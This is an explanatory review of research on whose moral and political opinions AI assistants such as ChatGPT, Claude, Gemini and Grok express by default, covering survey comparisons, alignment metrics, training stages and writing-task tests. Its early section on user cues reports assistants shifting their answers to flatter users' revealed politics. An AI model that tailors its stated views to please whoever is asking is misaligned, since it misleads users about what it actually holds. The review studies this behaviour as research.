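# Whose moral views AI models express by default on contested questions

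## What a default stance is, and which majorities it could reflect

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are public assistants built on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. People ask these assistants about contested moral questions such as abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty. For several years, researchers have been trying to determine whose moral opinions the answers resemble and how the models came to express them.

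Suppose someone asks a model "Is abortion morally wrong?" and gives no hint of who they are or what they would like to hear. The model can take a position, set out several sides without choosing among them, or decline to give a view. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Claude declined to give its stance on abortion, saying it aimed "to remain neutral" and offering medical, legal and ethical information instead. Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, took a position on the death penalty, saying it shouldn't exist, in an example cited in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). In a Washington Post test of political questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro set out both sides in 93% of cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still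 lean left on political questions*.

A single model can also give all of these answers to the same question. For *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five. The model answered yes in 41.5% of cases and no in 30.7%. In another 26.1% it discussed the complexity of ethical choices without taking a side, and in 1.7% it declined to answer. A model's stance distribution on a question is the share of its answers that are in favor, against and neutral.

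Researchers partly decide for themselves what counts as discussing a question and what counts as refusing it. The replication *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examined 344 GPT-4o replies that the original sorting rule places in the non-committal group, and found that 291 were long refusals that also discussed the ethics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, instead counts every answer without a position as a refusal. Refusal rates from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking what each study counted.

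A model's **default stance** is the position, balance or refusal it produces when the user asks for no particular viewpoint or persona. Small cues about the user can move a model off its default. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six assistants in which scripted users revealed their politics in small talk before asking the question. On abortion, GPT mirrored every user, Grok accommodated only conservatives, and Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. These answers can differ considerably from what the same assistant tells someone who hasn't revealed their politics.

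The definition of a default stance should include refusals, because training or a rule produces them and they need explaining as much as a "yes" does. Santurkar and colleagues go further and say that any response, even a refusal, encodes an opinion. That may be too strong, since someone who won't discuss abortion at dinner hasn't taken a side on it.

A **contested moral question** is one on which informed people disagree because of their values and not only because of facts. Of Timoneda's topics, abortion is contested, while climate change has ample scientific evidence behind it and Nazism is morally settled. Five of the six assistants kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, made a similar distinction in a survey of American morals, described in *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026).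 Pew asked about behaviours that people debate, leaving out murder and stealing at one extreme and asking for directions at the other.

A question can be contested worldwide even when nearly everyone within each country agrees on it. For example, only 5% of adults in Germany and Sweden each call homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 96% in Nigeria.

### The majority depends on who is counted

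Saying that a model's answer matches "the majority" is meaningful only if one names the reference population, the group whose opinions one compares with the model's answers. The choice of population matters a great deal on abortion. In the first months of 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether having an abortion is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The percentages below come from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) and leave out people who said that it depends or gave no answer.

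| Country | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Not a moral issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5 | 74 | 18 |
| Germany | 15 | 54 | 26 |
| Japan | 18 | 50 | 29 |
| Poland | 32 | 30 | 14 |
| United States | 47 | 21 | 31 |
| Turkey | 51 | 12 | 25 |
| India | 67 | 10 | 13 |
| Brazil | 73 | 10 | 14 |
| Nigeria | 86 | 3 | 9 |
| Indonesia | 93 | 2 | 4 |

A majority calls abortion unacceptable in nine of the 25 countries, so disapproval is the minority position if each country counts equally. But the nine include India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, and disapproval comes out ahead if countries are weighted by population. Neither way of counting is obviously right for a product that people use worldwide.

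No majority of Americans chooses any of Pew's three answers on the morality of abortion, and the leading answer depends on the form of the question. When "not a moral issue" is an option, "morally wrong" is the most common choice. Gallup asks only whether a behaviour is morally acceptable or morally wrong, and its *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that "acceptable" led by 49% to 41% in May 2026. The two polls were a year apart, but the missing third option probably accounts for most of the difference, because Americans who see no moral issue have to choose another answer. Few Americans choose either extreme when the options are more finely graded. Pew Research Center's *America's Abortion Quandary* (2022) found that just 7% of US adults called abortion morally acceptable in all cases and 13% called it morally wrong in all cases. A model that answers "it depends on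 the circumstances" may look evasive to a researcher but be close to what most Americans think.

A default stance could also reflect the majority view among professional philosophers, which can differ from the American public's. In a large 2020 survey, 82% of the philosophers who answered the abortion question called first-trimester abortion permissible, absent special circumstances, and 13% called it impermissible. (Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and more than half of those worked in the United States.) 75% of the philosophers called capital punishment impermissible, whereas 52% of Americans told Gallup that the death penalty is morally acceptable. The two groups differ even more on eating meat. Evans and Corichi report that 96% of US adults have no moral objection to it, while 48% of the philosophers thought it permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances.

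A single answer therefore cannot show which group's views a model reflects. A model that calls abortion permissible agrees with most Swedes, most philosophers and most American Democrats. To find out which group it matches best, researchers need its answers to several questions on which these groups disagree, such as eating meat or the death penalty.

Pollsters do not sample some of the populations whose majority views a model could reflect on these questions. Santurkar and colleagues list the people whose opinions shape a model: internet users who wrote the training text, crowdworkers who gave feedback on the model's answers, and the designers. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a policy brief on the same research, notes that some of OpenAI's crowdworkers were in Kenya, where 81% of adults call abortion unacceptable. That figure is weak evidence of the workers'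 own views, since a firm that hires for English and computer skills does not draw a random sample of Kenyans. A model's users are also unpolled, and Timoneda cites company figures of over 900 million a month each for OpenAI's and Google's assistants.

We can guess how some of these groups differ from the general public. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026) found in *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* that adults with less education disapprove more often of nearly every behaviour on Pew's list. In the United States, 59% of Christians say abortion is wrong, compared with 23% of the religiously unaffiliated. If web authors or a company's staff are more educated and less religious than their neighbours, their majority will be more permissive than the national one. This is an inference from their likely make-up, and nobody has surveyed these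 groups as Pew surveyed Poland.

### Where opinions can enter during training

A developer turns raw text into an assistant in several stages, and each of them gives somebody's opinions a way in.

In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. To do this well, it has to learn what people tend to write about every subject, including abortion. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. Timoneda notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" is likely to continue with a question about Germany. The model's opinions at this stage come from the people who wrote the text and from the developer's choice of what to include.

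In **supervised fine-tuning**, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with the answers it should give. Timoneda cites research in which about 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, were enough to teach a model to follow instructions it hadn't been trained on. The people who write the example answers can therefore set how the model handles moral questions well beyond those in the examples.

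**Preference optimization** makes a model more likely to give answers that people or models preferred than ones they rejected. In the version Timoneda outlines, the model writes four to nine answers to a prompt, and raters (people the developer pays or invites to judge answers) rank them from best to worst. The developer trains a reward model on those rankings and uses it to score new answers. The rankings can reflect a rater's own view of euthanasia, and also the rulebook's description of a good answer.

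A **system prompt** is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. A company can use it to tell the model how to handle political questions, and can rewrite it at any time without retraining the model.

### Three explanations for a default

Companies publish only some of what they do at these stages, so, as Timoneda points out, outsiders can seldom trace an answer back to the stage it came from. That leaves three candidate explanations for a model's default stance, and under each one the stance would reflect a different majority.

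One explanation is that the model favours a view because it is common in the text the model learned from. The majority is then a majority of written passages, so prolific authors count many times and people who never write are not counted. If this explanation is right, the lean should already be present in the base model, and training on different text should produce a different lean. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) compares a historically bounded model with a present-day one on twelve questions, including contraception, euthanasia, abortion and interracial marriage, all phrased so that a reader in 1930 would have understood them. The two models take opposite sides on ten of the twelve. The researchers selected the questions and say they are not a neutral sample of moral topics, so the result does not show how often the models would disagree in general, but it does make it hard to believe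 that the text is irrelevant.

Another explanation is that the model gives the answers preferred by the people who ranked its outputs, so its default stance reflects the majority view among those raters. If so, we would expect the stance to appear or change between the base model and the finished assistant, and to move toward the views of the groups the raters come from. Santurkar and colleagues did find that models trained on human feedback matched the US public less well than base models did, though that comparison needs fuller discussion.

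The last possibility is that a default stance reflects deliberate policy. A neutrality policy is a developer's or government's written rule on how a model should treat disputed questions. Where such a rule governs the answer, the relevant majority may be only that of a committee. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company did not want to end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The best sign of policy in Timoneda's experiment comes from a question about pineapple on pizza. Every assistant went along with the user, including those that refused to take a side on abortion. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy and not a missing capacity. The contrast does rule out inability, but raters who disliked opinionated answers on abortion and didn't mind them on pizza could have produced it without any written rule.

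The explanations can also be true together, and in practice they overlap. Raters follow a developer's instructions, so a ranking can reflect the rater's moral views, the developer's rules, or a mixture of the two that neither could separate afterwards.

### Political opinion as a stand-in

Much of the evidence on these explanations comes from studies of political opinion, largely for practical reasons. Pollsters have long asked the public multiple-choice policy questions and broken down the answers by group, and researchers can give a model the same questions. Santurkar and colleagues built their test from 1,498 Pew questions on topics "ranging from abortion to automation", and *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) covers 107 political issues in Sweden. Political opinion is also a reasonable substitute for moral opinion on some famous questions, where party is a fair guide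 to people's moral views. Evans and Corichi report that 71% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats call abortion morally wrong, while 20% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats say the same of the death penalty.

A model's political lean is a poor guide to its views on moral questions that don't divide the parties. 93% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats say extramarital affairs are wrong, while 9% and 7% say the same of contraception. We can therefore predict almost nothing from a model's left lean about what it will say to a user who is thinking of cheating on a spouse. The link between party and moral views also varies by country. Only 5% of Swedes object to abortion, so it can hardly divide Swedish parties as it does American ones.

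A survey question about policy can also fail to measure moral views on the same topic. Mitchell (2026), in *Public Opinion on Abortion*, reports that 60% of US adults want abortion legal in all or most cases, yet 47% call it morally wrong. In 2022 Pew found that 48% of US adults thought there were circumstances in which abortion is morally wrong but should still be legal, as quoted in Deseret News' *The under-discussed middle ground in the abortion debate*. A model could therefore answer in a survey that abortion should be legal and also call it wrong without contradicting itself.

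## Which groups' survey answers models resemble

Researchers mostly learn whose opinions a model matches by giving it an opinion poll and comparing its answers with people's. Several results that appear to be facts about a model's morals depend on how the researcher carried out one step of the comparison.

### From a poll item to a score

A researcher takes a multiple-choice question that a pollster has already put to a large sample of people and gives it to the model with its lettered options and no description of the user. The question is forced-choice, meaning the model must pick a listed option. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so Santurkar and colleagues did not need to ask each question many times. They took the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on, ignored all other continuations, and rescaled the numbers to add up to one. They left out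 the "refused" option and compared refusals separately. The resulting percentages can be compared with those for Democrats, widows or the whole country.

The comparison needs a measure of distance that respects the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "always wrong", a model that answers "usually wrong" is closer to them than one that answers "never wrong", yet a measure that checks only for overlap would give both the same score. Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to turn one set of percentages into the other, where moving all of the probability by one option counts as 1. With N options the distance cannot exceed N − 1, so dividing by N − 1 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Alignment is one minus that figure, averaged over the questions:

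A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ ( 1 − WD(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1) )

D₁ and D₂ are the two sets of answers, WD is the Wasserstein distance, and the sum runs over every question q in the set Q. A score of 1 means the answers match exactly on every question.

Suppose a group of people splits sharply over the invented survey question "Is it wrong for a doctor to help a dying patient end their life?" and three imaginary models answer it as follows.

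| | Always wrong | Usually wrong | Rarely wrong | Never wrong | Average (1 to 4) | Alignment with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 2.5 | |
| One-sided model | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 3.8 | 0.57 |
| Middling model | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | 0.73 |
| Random model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.5 | 0.90 |

To turn the group's answers into the one-sided model's, we move 40% of the probability three options along, from "always" to "never", and 10% one option, from "usually" to "rarely". The distance is 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3, and the alignment is 1 − 1.3/3, or about 0.57.

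The middling model has exactly the group's average but never gives the answers that 80% of the group chose. Comparing only averages would make it look like a perfect match. Matching a group's average answer and reproducing its spread of answers are therefore separate claims, and a study can support one without the other. The random model scores 0.90 without favouring any answer, because the group is so divided. So a model can get a high alignment score on a divisive question because it has no settled answer, not only because it resembles a particular group.

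### American and international polls

Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 US demographic groups on OpinionQA, their set of 1,498 Pew questions. All nine models are long out of date, so the results are historical, but they set the pattern for later work. None of the models matched the US public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was, and most models matched the public about as poorly as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

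The base models' survey answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well off, and who were often not religious. AI21's model trained on human feedback still behaved much like a base model, so such training does not always cause this shift. Every model matched poorly with people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. The questions cover policy and personal life as well as morals, and on religion, even OpenAI's two most liberal models were closest to conservatives.

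The models trained with human feedback also matched the overall public less well, only partly because they had come to resemble different groups. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, even on subjects that divide Americans. When the researchers exaggerated each political group's preference for its most popular answer, the model's answers matched the exaggerated results for liberals and moderates. The model no longer reflected the range of opinion within those groups or the opinions of everyone else.

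Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, applied the method to international surveys. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of beliefs in many countries. They tested one Anthropic model, using a similarity measure that ignores the order of the answer options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the questions were in Russian, its answers were still not closest to those of people in Russia. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of human-feedback training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. This seems to conflict with the shift in OpenAI's models,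 but a test of one model can't show which result is typical.

They add that models with human-feedback training tend to distribute probability less evenly over the options than base models do. This complicates the American comparison because an even distribution scores well when the public is divided, as the random model in the table shows. Evenness may explain part of the base models' better match with the public, and even their match with moderates, if moderates are the most evenly split group. The move towards liberals is harder to explain this way, because a model that puts 99% on one answer can't owe its score to evenness.

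### Moral judgments of the model's own

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the act was in each of 116 short scenes of wrongdoing, on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompts did not specify a country or persona. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenes for an earlier study.

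The scenes come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed to explain why liberals and conservatives disagree. The theory groups moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. A teenager laughing at an amputee violates care. An employee who jokes with competitors about his firm's bad year violates loyalty, and a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it violates sanctity. American liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more equally.

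The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as Americans did. But they were harsher than the American average on violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient on violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average in this same liberal direction.

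The trend with capability is the more striking result, but it is less certain. Kirgis infers it from a plot that reduces all the ratings to two dimensions, and compares the models with only one sample of Americans. The newest models tested, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind today's, so we don't know whether the drift has continued. The loyalty gap may not be about politics. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty in these scenes, and companies train their models to be honest.

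A different questionnaire gave the opposite result with earlier models. *AI Psychometrics* reports that several models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. That study used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people say how relevant considerations such as loyalty are to their moral judgments, without judging any particular act. The difference may reflect changes in the models, but the choice of questionnaire probably matters too. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models endorsed in a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in realistic dilemmas, and found a correlation of only 0.32, slightly below the 0.41 found for people.

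Models' answers to World Values Survey questions resemble those of populations that psychologists call WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) lists social and moral values among the themes on which models came closest to those countries. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions to 12 models, including four from Chinese developers. Researchers use answers to these questions to place countries on a map with two axes, one from concern with survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. Ten models gave complete enough answers to appear on the map, all in the self-expression half.

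One of the ten questions asks whether homosexuality is justifiable, from 1 for never to 10 for always. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models answered 10 every time. A population can average 10 only if everyone in it answers 10, and even in Sweden some people don't. The prompts named no country and asked for no particular view, but they did tell the model that it was a human being, so the result isn't quite a default stance.

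*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts World Values Survey respondents into five types according to their general values. Current models came closest to the smallest type, the 10.5% of respondents with extreme scores for power and high scores for self-direction. They were further from the largest type, the 37% who prize independent thought and new experience and are most common in English-speaking countries and East Asia, so the models do not simply resemble a typical Westerner. This is weak evidence about contested moral questions, because the closest of five types may still be a poor match, and we can infer little about a person's view of euthanasia from their interest in power. It does show that the best-matching group depends on which values the researcher measures.

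### Estimating what other people believe

Many of the studies cited on models' moral values test whether a model can predict what people in a named country believe, not which views it expresses by default. A model could estimate perfectly how many Nigerians oppose abortion and still call abortion permissible when a user in Lagos asks.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with survey answers on 19 topics from 55 countries in the World Values Survey, and on eight topics from 39 countries in a 2013 Pew survey. It compared the probability a model gave to a sentence such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" with the probability of the same sentence ending in "never justifiable", and repeated this with four more pairs of words. Scores run from −1 (never justifiable) to +1 (always justifiable).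 On the World Values Survey topics, the survey answers averaged −0.58, while the models' averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.47. On the Pew topics, the survey answers averaged −0.24, and the models' averages ranged from 0.16 to 0.25.

The models also understated how much countries disagree. The variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey and at most 0.021 in any model. The shortfall was largest on sex before marriage and homosexuality, and also large on casual sex, divorce and euthanasia. On homosexuality, GPT-2 Medium's variance between countries was 0.011, compared with 0.209 in the survey. The model also scored 0.58 on this topic, while the survey average was −0.40.

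There are several reasons to be quite cautious about these numbers. All five models are tiny by current standards, and the largest is a version of GPT-2. A difference between the probabilities of two sentences is also not a moral rating. If "right" ends sentences more often than "wrong", a model will look permissive whatever its training text contained about abortion. The researchers also counted missing survey answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes people look slightly more disapproving than they are, though hardly enough to explain gaps of this size. Finally, the study measured disagreement between national averages, so it doesn't show whether a model reflects disagreement within a country, such as among Brazilians.

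Larger models estimate national opinion better, but how much better depends on the prompt. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for only a rating, and its answers had a correlation of 0.50 with the World Values Survey. Across all their models, the errors were about 0.60 for abortion and homosexuality, compared with 0.38 for euthanasia and 0.36 for the death penalty, all on the same scale. In the later *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) had GPT-4o recall the country's norms and reason about them before giving a rating, and averaged five answers. The correlation with the same survey rose to 0.89. Claude 3 Opus, the best of their 20 models, reached 0.90.

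A correlation this high is compatible with the earlier finding that models overstate acceptability, because a model that rated every act half a point too acceptable could still have a correlation of 1. A model can also score well by ranking the topics correctly without distinguishing between countries, because the topics include acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as stealing and wife-beating. The regional figures are more informative. Averaged over the models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest.

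Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, found a similar divide when they compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. Their full paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, the researchers asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would rate statements about six moral foundations, and repeated each question ten times. The models overstated the moral concerns of people in countries such as the United States and Australia and understated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The pattern held when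 the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries and questioned the models in the local languages.

In most countries the models also guessed too low on purity, the foundation that Kirgis calls sanctity. Models' own judgments are lenient on this foundation, so their leanings may affect how they estimate other people's views. This is uncertain because the two studies used different models and questions, and because the people in the 48-country survey answered online and may be more educated and better connected than their compatriots.

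Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four recent models' own answers with their estimates of how people in different countries would answer. They used 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country, and treated a model's answer to the plain English question as its default. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's default answers lay 0.34 from the answers of people in the country concerned. When the researchers asked how someone from that country would respond, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.26 on average and the gap shrank to 0.27. GPT-5.4 could therefore estimate some national differences that its default answers did not reflect, so an accurate estimate of a country's views is not evidence of what a model answers by default.

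The estimates improved least on the default for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues think this is because the default needed less adjustment for those countries. This is indirect evidence that recent models' default answers are still close to those of English-speaking countries.

### An average without a spread

Durmus and colleagues give the clearest moral example of a model failing to reproduce the spread of people's answers. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, their model put 67% of its probability on "depends on the situation" and 0.8% on "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Americans and 31% of Russians chose. When asked how a Russian would respond, it put 74% on "morally unacceptable", more than twice the actual Russian share, and 0.5% on "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians chose.

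More recent models also match the human average closely but vary little from one another. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, ten models responded to 3,000 dilemmas, and their ranking of values correlated at 0.99 with the ranking in the human data. Any two models agreed just as closely, while individual people differed substantially. A user who dislikes one assistant's priorities would therefore gain little by trying another company's.

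Some common methods can't detect a spread of answers. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer per question from each model under each prompt, and a single answer can't match a divided group. For the invented group in the table, even the best single answer is 0.43 away. Part of the 0.34 gap for GPT-5.4 must therefore come from people disagreeing with each other, and the study doesn't separate that part from the model's lean. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) instead prompts for the spread directly, as the share of adults in a given country and year who would choose each point on a ten-point scale of how justifiable homosexuality or abortion is. The answer is again an estimate about other people.

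Even a model that matches people's average and spread on each question could combine answers in ways that people do not. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for instance, are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, calculated the correlation between each pair of answers, first across people and then across repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two patterns. The patterns for any two countries in the study were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. The pattern for a Mistral model whose averages were very close to Americans' was 1.62 away, because its answers were much more strongly correlated with each other than people's are.

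### Which findings survive the critique

Libovický mainly criticizes the comparison of averages itself. The study put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models, varying whether the model reasoned before giving a number and whether the researcher sampled many answers or took only the most probable one. Researchers often make these two choices without much comment. With reasoning and sampling, the Mistral model's distance from Americans was 0.022, about the same as the distance between two Western countries. With reasoning and only the most probable answer, it was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgments, and they argued that earlier conclusions about those judgments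 do not stand.

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure how much of this is noise. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation across 30 wordings of the prompt, then divided the total by the variation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 42% of cases, meaning the noise was larger than the differences between models. A friendly or combative tone in the prompt could move a model by up to 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its initial one in 25 of 29 rewordings.

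Survey results are still useful. The ratio shows only whether a researcher can tell one model from another. If every model gave the same permissive answer, even a little noise would produce a high ratio because the models would not differ from one another, but they would all still differ from Indonesian opinion. Of the survey findings, this shared lean holds up best. Researchers have found it with different polls, formulas and generations of models, and Nguyen and Ahmad found it again while criticising the method. They suspect that it comes partly from the test, since they asked only ten questions, all in English. But Wedgwood and colleagues asked 101 questions in seven languages, and changing the language alone brought the answers hardly any closer to those of people who speak it.

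The evidence for the narrow spread of answers is also fairly strong, because the pattern appears both in a model's probabilities and in its repeated answers. GPT-4o, for example, answered 10 every time on homosexuality. The drift with capability that Kirgis reports remains tentative until someone reproduces it with other wordings. All of these results come from questions with listed options, so they don't establish what a model writes in an ordinary conversation.

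Rankings of individual models and claims that a particular model is closest to a particular country are the least reliable. Of Nguyen and Ahmad's ten questions, the one on abortion was the least reliable, with a typical noise ratio of 1.38, and Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer all 30 wordings of it. The same model always refused the question on homosexuality. Excluding these refusals from the average does not solve the problem, because the questions that models refuse are often the ones on which countries differ most.

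## Whether the stance holds in ordinary requests

People usually ask an assistant for an essay, a speech or advice, and few ask it to choose between four listed opinions on sex outside marriage. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argued that forced-choice answers poorly predict how a model handles ordinary requests, because its answers change when it can write freely.

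### The forced-choice objection

The test case was the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Twenty-nine of the statements concern personal values, religion or sex. The quiz offers two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave the quiz to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

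Röttger and colleagues first removed that pressure by showing ten models the statements and options without telling them to choose. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. Even the most compliant model, from the French company Mistral, made no valid choice on about a quarter of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. But only six of the 100 were refusals, while 63 argued both sides and 22 argued for one side. A model's statement that it has no opinions therefore doesn't reliably show whether the rest of its reply takes a position.

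They then reworded the question in ten nearly identical ways for two models that did choose an answer when told to, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and the Mistral model on 14. Rewording the question could move a model's overall position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same quiz.

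Finally, the researchers asked these two models to give their opinions in blog posts, podcasts and other free text. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for the Mistral model, most multiple-choice answers agreed and most free-text answers disagreed. No statement moved the other way. Röttger and colleagues note that most changes made the models look more right-wing and libertarian. But since every change was from "agree" to "disagree", the political direction depends on how the statements were worded. A simpler explanation is that these models tended to agree with a statement when it came with a list of options.

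The free-text prompts still instructed the models to take a clear stance, so the results don't show how often a model would take one unasked. Both models are also long out of date. The experiment does show that a model's multiple-choice answer may not carry over to an essay on the same subject.

Röttger and colleagues also discuss whether a model can "have" a stance at all. One view is that a language model can play many characters and that none of their opinions is the model's own. They reply that this fits base models better than assistants, because developers train assistants towards particular default positions. In their experiment, models gave the same answer on some statements however they were asked, while on others the answers varied as if drawn from a wide range of opinions. They therefore recommend local claims, such as how a model treats one issue in one kind of writing, over general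 claims such as "this model is libertarian". Having a stance is then a matter of degree, and a model may have a firmer stance on one question than on another.

An earlier paper, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer et al., 2023), tested 28 models on MoralChoice, a set of 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian in the road, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Models chose between two actions in each scenario, and the form of the question varied. Most chose the common-sense action in the obvious cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some models did have clear preferences in ambiguous cases, and the commercial models tended to agree with each other. The results come from older models, and the two-option format is open to the same objection as the quiz. Still, they suggest that models' stances are weakest,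 and most affected by wording, on the contested moral questions where people most want to know them.

### Stances in writing tasks

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic test. It takes 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing tasks, such as "write a blog about", from requests that people had sent to chatbots. The prompts named an issue, such as capitalism, without suggesting a side. Another model sorted each response into one of six groups: only in favour, mostly in favour, balanced, mostly against, only against, or a refusal.

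Each of the eight models tested in late 2024 gave the same type of response at least half the time on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, taking a side on 111 and giving balanced text on 69. That is far more consistent than the quiz results suggest. However, 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which almost everyone would want a model to take a side. The models also closely resembled each other, and on 20 issues with suitable polling, all of them were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters.

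*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, from Chalmers University of Technology and other universities, applied the method to newer models before Sweden's 2026 election. The researchers combined 107 proposals with 77 writing tasks and requested each text with no stated verdict, with the verdict that the proposal was a good idea, and with the verdict that it was a bad one. Six models produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish. The proposals include a ban on pornography, a ban on burqas in public and a third legal gender, but nothing on abortion or euthanasia. For prompts with no stated verdict, the table shows the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's texts gave the same type of response.

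| Model | Mostly or only in favour | Balanced | No type reached half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

No model was mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The prompts probably explain this more than the models' views do. One of the supposedly neutral prompts asked for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the euro", which assumes that it should. When given the *IssueBench* prompts, which named only the topic, GPT-4o-mini was mostly or entirely opposed on 44 issues.

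Responses to two proposals about gender show how much the wording matters. One proposal would introduce a third legal gender, and the other would repeal the country's Gender Recognition Act. Someone with settled views on gender would probably support one and oppose the other. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on the first and +0.79 on the second, so they mostly wrote in favour of whatever the prompt proposed. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, the conservative position on both.

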